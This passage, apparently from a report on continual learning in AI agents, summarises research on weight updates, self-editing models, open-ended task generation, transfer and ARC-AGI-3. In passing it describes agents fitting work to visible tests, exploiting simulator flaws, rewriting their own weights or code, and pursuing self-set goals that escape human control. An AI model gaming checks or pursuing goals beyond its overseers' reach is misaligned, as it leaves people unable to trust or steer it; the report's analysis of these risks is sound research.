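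Whether the model retained a fact depended mainly on how the researchers taught later facts. Facts taught by repetition survived about as well as the others if the researchers used varied examples to teach the later ones. Later training also seems to block access to a fact more than it erases it. Even when the model failed every question about a fact taught by repetition, it usually gave the original statement a higher probability than it did before learning the fact.

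Putting the fact in the prompt worked much better. The original model then got 91% of the questions right, though under more lenient marking. For single facts, a note in the prompt is currently the better choice.

Some companies already update the weights of models that people are using. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how the software company Cursor does this with its coding model, Composer. Cursor collects users' reactions, turns them into rewards and trains the model on them. It then tests that the model hasn't got worse, and can release a new version every five hours. In a comparative test with real users, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Cursor had previously used the same approach for Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million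 requests a day.

Composer needs billions of tokens from many users for each update, so this method wouldn't work for one shop. Javed objects to it because he wants to teach his own copy of a model something specific, without competing with 100,000 other people over what it should learn. *CLaaS* stores an agent's experiences and trains on them repeatedly in an attempt to learn from less data.

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) used no training algorithm. They gave a model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights and let it write and test changes. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new mathematics problems by 6.6 percentage points. At least part of the improvement came because the edited model was less likely to get stuck repeating itself until it ran out of space.

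Five of the first eight sessions ended without any change, and each session started from the original weights, so the improvements did not accumulate. *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) describes a method that lets improvements accumulate. If an edit helps on problems that the model didn't use while writing it, the edit becomes permanent and the changed model writes the next one.

### How much agents learn during a task

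ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) measures how agents with frozen weights improve while they work. It has 134 tasks, including 39 in science and machine learning, 36 in software engineering, 19 in professional work such as finance and law, and 8 games. Human experts needed 57 hours per task on average, and up to 320. Agents work on each task for at least 12 hours, and the researchers analysed about 38,000 hours of this work.

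The agent gets feedback from two loops. In the inner loop, it runs tests and simulations in its own workspace any number of times. In the outer loop, it submits its work to a separate judge, which applies hidden tests or criteria and returns a score or comments. This can reveal that the agent has fitted its work only to the tests it can see. Similarly, an agent running a shop could check a new price list for errors by itself, but it could learn only from customers whether the prices were good.

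Averaged over all the tasks, each model's best score so far closely followed this curve:

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

$S(t)$ is the score after $t$ hours, $S_{\max}$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time it takes to get halfway there, and $\beta$ is the slope, which sets how suddenly the improvement comes. For Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, a ceiling of 54.4, a midpoint of 0.83 hours and a slope of 1.06 fit the published scores well. After two hours the formula gives

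$$S(2) = \frac{54.4}{1 + (0.83/2)^{1.06}} = \frac{54.4}{1.394} \approx 39.0$$

| Hours | Score from the formula | Measured score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.0 | 39.0 |
| 4 | 45.8 | 45.7 |
| 8 | 49.9 | 49.8 |
| 12 | 51.4 | 51.3 |
| 24 | 52.9 | not measured on all tasks |

Most of the improvement comes early, and a second 12 hours would add only about 1.5 points. On a smaller set of 18 tasks, 72-hour runs followed a curve of the same shape.

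The researchers explain the curve by treating each task as a large number of connected parts, where finishing one part makes related parts easier. Progress is slow at first because there is little to build on, and slow at the end because there is little left to do. If $x$ is the share of the ceiling reached so far, this gives

$$\frac{dx}{d\log t} = \beta x(1-x)$$

and the solution is the curve above. The logarithm reflects an assumption that harder parts take exponentially more searching to reach. This is plausible, but the good fit is only weak evidence for it, because three other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points compared with 0.39.

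The curve is also a poor guide to progress on any single task. In one task, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the analysis of the first gravitational wave detected. It made 224 submissions in 12 hours, and only 27 improved its best score by at least 0.1 points. The score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 in uneven jumps, separated by long stretches without progress. Averaging over 134 tasks largely smooths out these irregularities.

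A rising best score doesn't prove that an agent is learning, because repeated attempts can produce a better score by luck. Researchers tested Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks, with 12 hours for each. It averaged 43.0 when it worked in one continuous run. When they split the time into six separate attempts, deleted everything after each and counted only the best result, it averaged 36.1. The continuous run therefore scored 6.9 points higher than repeated fresh attempts, but it also kept its half-finished work, so some of the difference may come from having longer to finish the job.

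On 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 also scored higher with a context window of 1 million tokens than with one of 200,000, by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 points after 12 hours, even though both versions could keep notes in files.

Newer models improve their work faster. The researchers chose 18 tasks on which different models scored similarly on the first attempt, averaging about 7 points, and measured how much each model gained in two hours. The gain grew roughly eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. From the best models at each date, the researchers estimate that learning speed doubles about every three months. The trend can't last long on these tasks because scores stop at 100. It may also partly reflect greater skill, since a better programmer fixes a program faster without necessarily being a better learner.

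All these gains happened within a single run. The models' weights never changed, and an agent that started the same task again would have none of the context or files from its first attempt.

### ASH

Schneider, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ASH*, built an agent that does change its weights as it goes. ASH plays two video games that take dozens of hours, Pokémon Emerald and The Legend of Zelda: The Minish Cap, by looking at the screen and pressing buttons. It receives no reward. Instead, it looks out for key moments, which are scenes that appear in many people's videos of the game. If it goes too long without reaching a new one, it treats itself as stuck and does the following:

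1. It searches a large collection of internet videos for footage that resembles what it has recently seen.
2. It trains a second network on its own play to work out which button press leads from one screen to the next. The videos don't show which buttons the players pressed, so ASH needs this network to understand them.
3. It uses the second network to label the videos with the likely button presses.
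4. It trains its policy to imitate the labelled videos, and then continues playing from where it stopped.

ASH also keeps its most recent key moments as a long-term memory. After eight hours, it had reached an average of 11.2 out of 12 milestones in Pokémon and 9.9 out of 12 in Zelda. The strongest alternative got stuck at 9.3 and 7.8. Eight hours covers only the early part of each game, so it isn't clear whether ASH could finish them.

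ASH learns what the buttons do from its own experience, and learns when to press them from videos of people playing. This is efficient, but it works only if somebody has already recorded a solution. People have posted plenty of Pokémon videos, but probably none showing how to rescue a mug shop after a bad sale.

### Are context and notes enough?

Javed accepts that context can be useful, but he and Sutton insist on changing the weights too. He argues that new text changes a model's state, and the model then responds in ways it learned during training. He gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, and a note telling them to watch their feet would not be enough to fix this, but over two or three years of watching their feet they learn to walk again.

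The reasons for having an agent keep notes instead of updating its weights are mostly practical. Notes take little compute, people can read and correct them, and adding them doesn't damage the model's old skills. Safety tests of the weights also still apply, because the weights haven't changed. EdgeBench shows that a model can improve for many hours with frozen weights.

The evidence so far suggests that notes are better for facts and rules, while updating weights matters more for skills that are hard to write down. The Minecraft agents could save their skills as programs because they acted by writing code. ASH had to react to moving images, and in that setting the agents that kept their original weights got stuck. EdgeBench can't resolve the question because it leaves out tasks that depend mainly on vision, where notes would probably help least.

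A better test would give two copies of one model the same unfamiliar job for several months, with the same computing budget. Both would have a long context and good notes, but only one would update its weights. If the frozen copy stopped improving while the other kept getting better without losing old skills, Sutton would be right. If they stayed about equal, even on problems new to both, notes would be enough for that job. EdgeBench's longest runs lasted 72 hours, and none included an agent that updated its weights.

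## Where would an endless supply of tasks and goals come from?

An agent that learns from outcomes stops learning from a collection of tasks once it passes every test, because all its attempts then get the same score and GRPO relies on differences between scores. Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) say in *LILO* that developers already spend millions of pounds on new questions hard enough for the latest models. People would have to keep writing harder tasks for as long as the agent kept improving, so some researchers want a process that produces them endlessly.

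### What counts as open-ended

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness relative to an observer who tries to predict the series of artefacts a system produces, such as games, proofs or successive versions of an agent. The system is open-ended for that observer if the series is both novel and learnable.

Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting artefact number $T$ after seeing the first $t$. Novelty means that there is always something harder to predict further ahead:

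$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Learnability means that seeing more of the series makes the rest easier to predict:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)] \quad \text{whenever } t<t'<T$$

Suppose a potter brings out a new mug every week and a shopkeeper tries to predict the designs. After ten weeks, the shopkeeper's expected error is 0.3 for week 20 and 0.6 for week 40, so the later design is harder to predict. After 30 weeks, the expected error for week 40 has fallen to 0.4, so seeing more mugs has helped the shopkeeper predict it. An open-ended potter would have to keep producing designs forever that are harder to predict the further ahead they are, but become easier to predict as the shopkeeper sees more mugs.

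A mastered game fails the novelty half of the test. Someone who has worked out noughts and crosses will never see a surprising game between good players. Ordinary television static also fails it, because once the observer knows how the dots are distributed, later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. Repeatedly switching the set to new, unrelated kinds of noise provides plenty of novelty but fails on learnability, because the old channels don't help anyone predict the next one.

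Whether a supply of tasks counts as open-ended depends on who is watching and for how long. A series of aircraft designs could be open-ended for an engineering student, but not for a mouse, which would learn nothing from it, or an alien expert, who would find nothing new. To show why the length of time matters, Hughes and colleagues point to AdA, an agent that trained on a space of 25 billion tasks in the simulated world XLand. It kept gaining new abilities for about a month of training before it levelled off. Nobody can confirm that a process is endless by watching it, so the practical question is how long it keeps producing something new.

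### Opponents and obstacle courses

Self-play is the oldest of these methods. The agent plays against itself, so its opponent improves whenever it does and the game never becomes easy. AlphaGo Zero learned this way. The earlier AlphaGo, which also used self-play, found winning moves that professionals would rarely have chosen, and people have since improved by studying them. But the task is always to win at Go. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman et al., 2019) argues that no amount of self-play at Go would produce an agent that can write poetry or invent mathematics, so the environment has to change as well.

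POET creates obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker and trains walkers to cross them. It works like this:

1. It starts with flat ground and one untrained neural network to control the walker.
2. It trains each network on its own course, by trying 512 random variations of the network's weights and moving towards the ones that score best.
3. Once a walker scores at least 200, POET can make altered copies of its course with wider gaps, taller stumps, higher steps or rougher ground.
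4. It tries out the new courses and keeps only those where the score is between 50 and 300, which rules out the hopeless and the trivial. It gives priority to courses unlike the ones it already has.
5. Every so often, it tests the walkers on each other's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

Wang and colleagues trained new walkers directly on each of three hard courses that POET had made and solved. A score of 230 counts as solving a course, but the best scores in five attempts were 17.9 on the course with gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on the course with stumps. These walkers had learned to stop in front of the obstacles, because they lost 100 points for falling and almost nothing for standing still.

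The comparison is a little unfair because the researchers chose courses that POET had already solved, but it is still good evidence that practice on other courses can teach skills that direct training misses. However, POET can only vary the few kinds of obstacle people gave it, and Hughes and colleagues expect it to level off once its walkers can cross every possible terrain.

### Choosing tasks at the edge of ability

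POET's limits of 50 and 300 are rules of thumb. For tasks that an agent simply passes or fails, there is a calculation. Suppose the agent succeeds with probability $p$, and its advantage is its reward minus $p$. A success then has an advantage of $1-p$ and a failure has one of $-p$, so the average size of the advantage is

$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

This is largest when $p$ is one half. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) gives the chance that all $G$ attempts have the same result, in which case the agent learns nothing, as $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For eight attempts:

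| Success rate | Average size of advantage | Chance of eight identical results |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 92% |
| 10% | 0.18 | 43% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.8% |
| 90% | 0.18 | 43% |
| 99% | 0.02 | 92% |

*No Regrets* (2024) explains the product $p(1-p)$ by noting that the agent needs both successes to learn from, which it gets at rate $p$, and room to improve, which is $1-p$.

LILO applies this to language models. It tries four times as many questions as it needs, with eight attempts at each, and trains on those with the highest $p(1-p)$. With PPO on competition mathematics, it matched the ordinary method's best score in 40% as many training steps and finished at 21.8% instead of 19.1%. The extra attempts lengthened each step from 220 to 280 seconds, but it still reached that score in about half the time. The models were small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

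Tasks that a model solves about half the time have less of an advantage under GRPO, which gives rare successes extra weight. Even so, *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning* (2025) got its best results by aiming for a 50% success rate. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) found that training on medium-difficulty programming questions worked at least as well as training on easy ones, while training on hard ones led to lower scores on the programming test.

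No selection method helps once the agent has mastered the whole collection. *Frontier Learning* (Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses programs that generate new puzzles during training. One program generates puzzles in which the model must reach a target number by arithmetic. One setting might use four numbers up to 10 and a target up to 100, and another might use six numbers up to 100 and a target up to 1,000. The method keeps a list of settings whose puzzles the model can sometimes solve, and makes small random changes to those settings to find harder ones. On a task called DICE, the method reached 71.8, compared with 33.3 for the alternatives, which had stopped improving. But people had to write a generator for every type of puzzle.

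### Models that set their own tasks

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a language model both write and solve puzzles. The model proposes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The system rejects the proposal if the program crashes, uses forbidden packages or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise it hides part of the puzzle, and the model has to predict the output, find an input that would produce it, or write a program that fits several examples. Python then checks the answer.

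The model also gets a reward for setting a good task, equal to 1 minus its success rate at solving the task. A task it always solves therefore gets no reward. A task it never solves also gets none, because otherwise the model could get the highest reward by setting impossible tasks.

If the model solves a task in four of eight attempts, the reward for setting it is 0.5, and if it succeeds only once, the reward is 0.875. The formula favours the hardest tasks the model can still solve over those it solves half the time. *SPICE* (2025), another self-play method, did better on all its tests with a reward that peaks at a 50% success rate. But Faro and colleagues score each puzzle with essentially the same formula as Absolute Zero, and it worked well. They had also changed GRPO so that a puzzle with one success in eight has as much total influence as one with four. The best difficulty probably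 depends on how the training method weights rare successes.

Absolute Zero raised the average score of a coding model with 7 billion parameters from 40.2 to 50.4 across mathematics and programming. This was 1.8 points above the score of the best comparable model, which had trained on problems people had selected. The "zero" means only that this stage of training used no such problems. The model had already pre-trained on human text and code, and Zhao and colleagues chose the three types of puzzle and used Python to provide correct answers.

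### Generated worlds

A world model can supply environments for an agent to practise in. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that turns a written description into a world that a person or an agent can move around in. It generates 24 frames a second, each based on the description, the earlier frames and the latest action. The worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes, and the system can reproduce a place as it looked up to a minute earlier.

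DeepMind placed a version of its game-playing agent SIMA in worlds generated by Genie 3 and gave it goals to reach by moving around. This showed that an agent can carry out fairly long sequences of actions there, but not that it learns anything useful. Genie 3 isn't given the agent's goal, so the training reward has to come from somewhere else.

Its successor, Genie 4, came out as a research preview on 27 October 2026. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model* reports that it adds sound and keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as before. The two-minute limit probably refers to its memory of what it has already shown. news.at's *Genie 4* describes a demonstration in which an agent based on Gemini watches the simulation, divides a goal into steps and checks its progress. Two minutes is long enough for an agent to practise crossing a room, but far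 too short for it to practise running a shop.

### Searches that improve programs

Some systems search for better programs instead of training a network. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve maintains a population of programs, uses language models to alter the more successful ones, runs the results and keeps the best. It also preserves some variety so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that researchers used it to prove new limits on how closely fast algorithms can approximate the best answer to certain problems, including a version of the travelling salesman problem.

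The programs are the open-ended part, because nobody lists them in advance. People supply the problem, the starting program and usually the evaluator that scores each attempt, which can be a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the hidden constraints and rewards that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. For example, if the shopkeeper asked only for a program that packs the most mugs into a box, the program might well leave out the padding.

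*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) applies a similar search to coding agents that rewrite their own code. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement, but it uses tests instead of proofs. It keeps an archive of agents, picks some as parents, and has each parent modify itself to produce a new agent. A mediocre agent can stay in the archive and later have excellent descendants.

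Here the agents' designs are open-ended, but people set the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, and the agents can't edit them. Later systems change some of this. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides the search by how promising a whole line of descendants is. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. The paper calls the result fully open-ended. That seems too strong, because a system that edits its own procedure still needs an outside test of whether the edits helped.

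### What goes wrong with generated tasks

A generator can easily produce tasks that are trivial or impossible, and trying a task a few times doesn't always show whether it is either. *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026) gives an example from the strategy game StarCraft. A team of agents fought well enough to outnumber the enemy but then lost to the last opponent. Its success rate was 0%, so a method based on success rates would have given no sign that the team could learn from the task. A model that was shown the video recommended more practice on the same task, and the team went on to win about 80% of the time.

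An agent trained in a simulated world may also learn to exploit the simulation's errors. Suppose customers in a generated shop forget every price after two minutes. The agent could raise its prices each time they forgot, which would be very profitable in the simulation but would drive away real customers. According to news.at, DeepMind says that objects in Genie 4 can change during longer sessions and that complex physics still needs work. A Python interpreter doesn't have this problem, because it runs practice programs exactly as it would run real ones.

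Even a solvable task in a perfect simulator can be pointless. A generator could set multiplication problems with more and more digits, and the agent could keep learning from them without becoming any more useful. Hughes and colleagues address this by having the observer's measure of error cover only what the observer wants to predict. That makes the definition work, but somebody still has to choose the observer. If the big world hypothesis is right, the real world already contains more than any agent can learn, so choosing well may matter more than generating more tasks.

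One approach is to use a language model to choose tasks. OMNI and its successor OMNI-EPIC use one to pick tasks that are within the agent's reach and that a person would find interesting. Pantè and colleagues also give the model recordings of the agent at work. In StarCraft, this produced better training than numerical scores or written summaries alone. But language models learned what is interesting from human writing, so they may overlook tasks that nobody has thought worth trying, which are the ones that advocates of learning from experience care about most.

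### Subgoals and final goals

An agent can set its own tasks without choosing its own purpose. It pursues a subgoal because that helps it reach another goal, and a final goal for its own sake. If the shop agent decides to study customs rules because parcels keep getting stuck at the border, it has set itself a subgoal. If the shop then stopped selling abroad, an agent that was studying the rules to raise profit would stop studying them, but one that had made learning customs law a final goal would continue, even if that hurt the shop.

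The systems described above choose tasks within limits that people set. The model in Absolute Zero chooses which program to write, but people chose the formula that rewards it for a good one. POET has no target course, but people decided that walking forward earns points.

The distinction is harder to apply when the final goal is very broad. Hughes and colleagues discuss agents that generate their own goals and then learn to pursue them. If people rewarded such an agent simply for learning new things, every particular goal would be a subgoal, and people would have very little control over what the agent did. A shop agent with that reward might order 500 square mugs just to see how customers react. Hughes and colleagues consider steering such a system while keeping it open-ended to be an open problem.

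An agent that could rewrite its own reward would come closer to choosing its final goals, but its basis for preferring one reward to another would still come from its design or training. An agent doesn't need this ability to have an endless supply of tasks. The shopkeeper wants an agent that can decide for itself to learn customs law but keeps profit as its goal.

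## Does skill learned in one domain carry over to others?

Suppose the agent has run the mug shop for a year and the shopkeeper opens a bookshop. If that year makes the agent better at selling books, its skill has transferred. Otherwise, it has to learn every new job from the beginning, and someone has to bear the consequences of its mistakes each time.

Good results in the bookshop wouldn't prove transfer, because the agent might have done just as well without the mugs. A fair test compares two copies of the same model:

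$$\text{transfer} = S_{\text{books}}(\text{trained on mugs}) - S_{\text{books}}(\text{not trained on mugs})$$

If the first copy handles 70% of the bookshop's tasks well and the second handles 65%, the transfer is 5 percentage points. Transfer can also be negative. For example, bookshops can often return unsold books to the publisher, and an agent used to mugs might never think of doing so.

The bookshop tasks must also be held out, meaning the agent never trained on them. This is hard to guarantee for a language model, which may have read hundreds of guides to bookselling in pre-training. The subtraction cancels out the effect of that reading if both copies read the same guides. It fails if the two agents had different pre-training or if there was no second agent, and many reports of transfer have one of these faults.

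### Agents trained across many games

DeepMind ran one of the cleaner tests of transfer in 2021 with XLand, a simulated 3D world that generates its own landscapes and games. Its agents learned by reinforcement learning alone, on about 3.4 million different tasks, with no training on text. They made some progress on nearly all of the held-out tasks that a person could do, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. With about 30 minutes of further training on difficult new tasks, these agents improved, while agents that started from scratch learned almost nothing in the same time.

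AdA, the 2023 successor mentioned earlier, could work out a new XLand task over a few attempts without changing its weights, about as quickly as people did. Both results are good evidence that practice on many tasks can teach an agent how to approach a new one. But all the tasks shared the same physics, the same body and the same kinds of objects, so the results show transfer between similar tasks more than transfer between domains.

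Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, plays commercial video games by watching the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. It is built on Gemini and learned largely from recordings of people playing. *SIMA 2* (2025) reports that the agent clearly beat its predecessor, SIMA 1, in two games that neither had trained on, the Viking survival game ASKA and a version of Minecraft. The report suggests that the agent's performance on its first attempts is approaching that of a person new to such games.

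SIMA 2's advantage over SIMA 1 is real, but the comparison can't separate what it learned by playing other games from what came from Gemini's pre-training. SIMA 1 had no large language model at its core, while SIMA 2 is built on Gemini, which was presumably trained on a great deal of text about Minecraft. So the fact that wood comes from trees was available to SIMA 2 before it played any game.

Later game-playing agents raise similar doubts. ByteDance trained Lumine (November 2025) on the role-playing game Genshin Impact, and it then completed the five-hour first chapter of Honkai: Star Rail with no further training. But both games have the same developer, so many of their menus and conventions are alike. NVIDIA's NitroGen (December 2025), which learned to imitate players from 40,000 hours of video covering more than 1,000 games, had a better comparison. On new games it succeeded up to 52%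 more often, in relative terms, than a model trained from scratch, which shows that skills learned by imitation can transfer too.

### Does practising mathematics help with anything else?

Developers do most of their reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other work that a program can check, so it matters whether the benefits carry over to other work. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on demonstrations. In one of their tasks, a model with 11 billion parameters had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In another task, the model learned to navigate streets with compass directions and was then tested with "left" and "right".

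| Model | Card game with new values (% solved) | Navigation with new directions (% of steps right) |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 11.5 | 80.8 |
| After reinforcement learning | 15.0 | 91.8 |
| After imitation | 3.4 | 1.3 |

Imitation training made the model much worse under the new rules, while reinforcement learning made it slightly better. But changing the rules of a task is a much smaller shift than moving to a new domain. Reinforcement learning also worked only after some fine-tuning on demonstrations, because without it the model couldn't follow the answer format well enough.

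In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics had not improved in other areas. They then trained two versions of Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone, one by reinforcement learning and one by imitation. The first carried its gains over to other kinds of task, while the second often lost general abilities. Imitation also changed the model's internal representations and choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did.

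That last finding suggests that some of reinforcement learning's apparent advantage in transfer may come from forgetting less. In reinforcement learning, the model practises on answers it wrote itself, so it can improve without changing much. Training on demonstrations written by someone else can change the model far more and damage skills it already had.

Later work weakens the claim in Chu and colleagues' title. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* that imitation had seemed to generalise poorly partly because every training example used the same instructions, so the model learned to ignore them. When the demonstrations included varied instructions and worked reasoning, imitation generalised about as well as reinforcement learning on the card game and a box-pushing puzzle. The TerminalHorizon experiment described earlier is another counterexample,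 since imitating recorded command-line work also improved a model's office automation and competition mathematics.

The quality and variety of the examples seem to matter at least as much as the choice between imitation and reward.

### From short tasks to longer ones

An agent may also fail to transfer a skill to a longer version of the same job. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (Nie, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with chains of simple table operations, such as sorting rows or selecting columns. At each step, the model received the tables made so far and had to choose the correct next operation from two options. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on four-step chains completed all 20 new four-step tasks, but only 5 of 20 eight-step tasks and none of the sixteen-step tasks.

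When Nie and colleagues hid the contents of every table except the one needed for the next step, the same model completed 18 of the 20 sixteen-step tasks. It had the skill to choose the right operation, but couldn't do so when all the older tables were visible.

They then trained separate models on sixteen-step tasks with different amounts of information visible, and tested them on 50 new tasks. They repeated each kind of training three times:

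| What the model saw in training | Completed with all tables shown | Completed with only the needed table shown |
|---|---|---|
| All tables | 35 to 49 | 24 to 50 |
| Only the needed table | 0 | 50 |
| The two newest tables | 2 | 50 |

A model could therefore go from a perfect score to zero on the same tasks because the screen showed more. Showing only the needed table also gives the model a hint about what to do next. The last row suggests that this hint isn't the whole explanation, because training that showed the two newest tables, which are chosen without looking at the answer, also failed to transfer. The extra text doesn't fully explain the drop either. When eight irrelevant tables were added to eight-step tasks, the model trained on four-step tasks still solved 7 out of 20, down from 8.

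These were small models learning by imitation, so the study can't show whether reinforcement learning would have done better. The pattern also had an exception in ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory, where a 27-billion-parameter model trained on the shorter view chose actions almost equally well in both views, matching the reference action 79% and 77% of the time. But more accurate choices did not always lead to more finished tasks. Compared with training on short tasks only, training on a mixture of short and long tasks raised agreement with the reference actions from 70% to 82%, but completions fell from 46 to 27 out of 90.

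A successful week running the shop is therefore weak evidence that the agent would succeed over a year. By December it will have eleven months of orders and messages in its context, and that clutter alone may make it perform worse.

### Why wide competence requires a world model

Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that, under certain conditions, an agent able to pursue many goals has an accurate model of its environment, which anyone could recover by observing its choices. This would be true even of an agent that had memorised a separate routine for each goal, because the routines together would amount to such a model.

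Suppose a shop sends discount vouchers to customers, and 30% of those who get one come back. The agent has learned this rate in some form but can't report it. To find out the rate, an experimenter asks the agent to press one of two buttons and then send ten vouchers. The agent succeeds if it pressed green and at most two customers return, or if it pressed blue and more than two return. At a 30% return rate, the chance of at most two returning is 38%, so a competent agent presses blue. When the experimenter raises the limit to three, the chance of at most three returning is 65%, so the agent presses green.

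The agent's switch between two and three shows that it expects about three returns in ten. The same trick works for the effect of any action in any situation, and longer goals give more precise answers. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, restates the bound as

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

$P$ is the true probability of some result, $\hat P$ is the estimate inferred from the agent's choices, and $n$ is the depth of the goals, meaning how many subgoals the agent may have to achieve in order. For every goal of that depth, the agent's probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. With $P = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the estimate is within 6.8 percentage points of $P$ at a depth of 101 and within 0.7 points at a depth of 10,001. At a depth of 1, the bound doesn't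 limit the error, so an agent that pursues only immediate goals may not need a model.

The original proof assumes quite a lot about the world and the agent:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
- An action's chances of leading to each result never change.
- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- It always makes the same choice in the same situation.

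Cifuentes drops the assumptions of full visibility and fixed choices, although if the agent chooses at random, the estimate is less accurate and $\delta$ must be below one half. He also shows that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original proof required. The other two assumptions remain, and a real shop violates both because customers' habits change and bankruptcy can't be reversed.

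The original setup also gives the agent its exact goal. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents that must infer their task from their own history alone. Because these agents receive no task label, any knowledge of the world must be in their memory.

More importantly for transfer, the theorem covers many goals but only one environment. A model of mug buyers would help the agent if the shopkeeper decided to aim for repeat customers instead of profit, but it might be useless for selling books. A 2024 result by Richens and Tom Everitt is more relevant because it covers agents that continue to do well when parts of the environment change. It shows that such agents must have learned an approximate model of what causes what. Neither result explains how an agent would acquire its model, or how quickly.

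### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 measures how quickly an agent can do this. It is a collection of 135 small puzzle games made by the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells it the rules or how to win. Each game has several levels, and in the later ones the agent has to combine what it learned in the earlier ones.

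*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games designed to make prior knowledge useless. They contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, and rely only on simple ideas such as objects, shapes and gravity. To check that two games were different, the designers tested whether one program that solved both could be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. They kept 110 games private and deliberately made them unlike the 25 public ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and at least two had to finish it without having seen it before.

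Scores depend on how many actions the agent takes compared with a fairly good human player. For each level the agent completes, its score is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{agent actions}}\right)^2$$

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. A low score can therefore mean that the agent finished slowly or never finished.

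When the benchmark came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest at 0.50%. With a program that researchers had designed after studying some of the public games, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game but 0% on another.

Scores have risen very quickly since then, with Claude Opus 5 reaching 30.2% in July and GPT-6 Astra reaching 99.9% in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. As it played, Astra wrote down a world model of each game, turning the game into a set of logical rules and inventing a shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves.

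The setup around the model makes a large difference. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other setup also preserves its earlier reasoning and summarises long histories. The scores below come from ARC Prize and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, who reports the standard scores published in December:

| Model | Notes only | Earlier reasoning preserved |
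|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown the same effect with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Chollet accepts such settings as fair if they are available to all users and nobody developed them for this benchmark. Whether a model could use its skill depended on the information available to it, as in Nie and colleagues' table experiments.

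It is less clear how much these scores reflect transfer. The format has been public since a preview in July 2025, so a developer could generate thousands of similar games and train on them. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that something like this happened with the two previous versions, which used static puzzles. It cites a test in which Gemini 3 correctly assumed which number stood for which colour, although the prompt didn't include this information.

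The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a test on a private set of puzzle games called Witness, where Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 could state the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before trying anything, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined its rules in a more unusual way. The creator of Witness thinks this is consistent with training on games of the same type. That would still be transfer, since the private games were new, but it would be narrower than the scores suggest.

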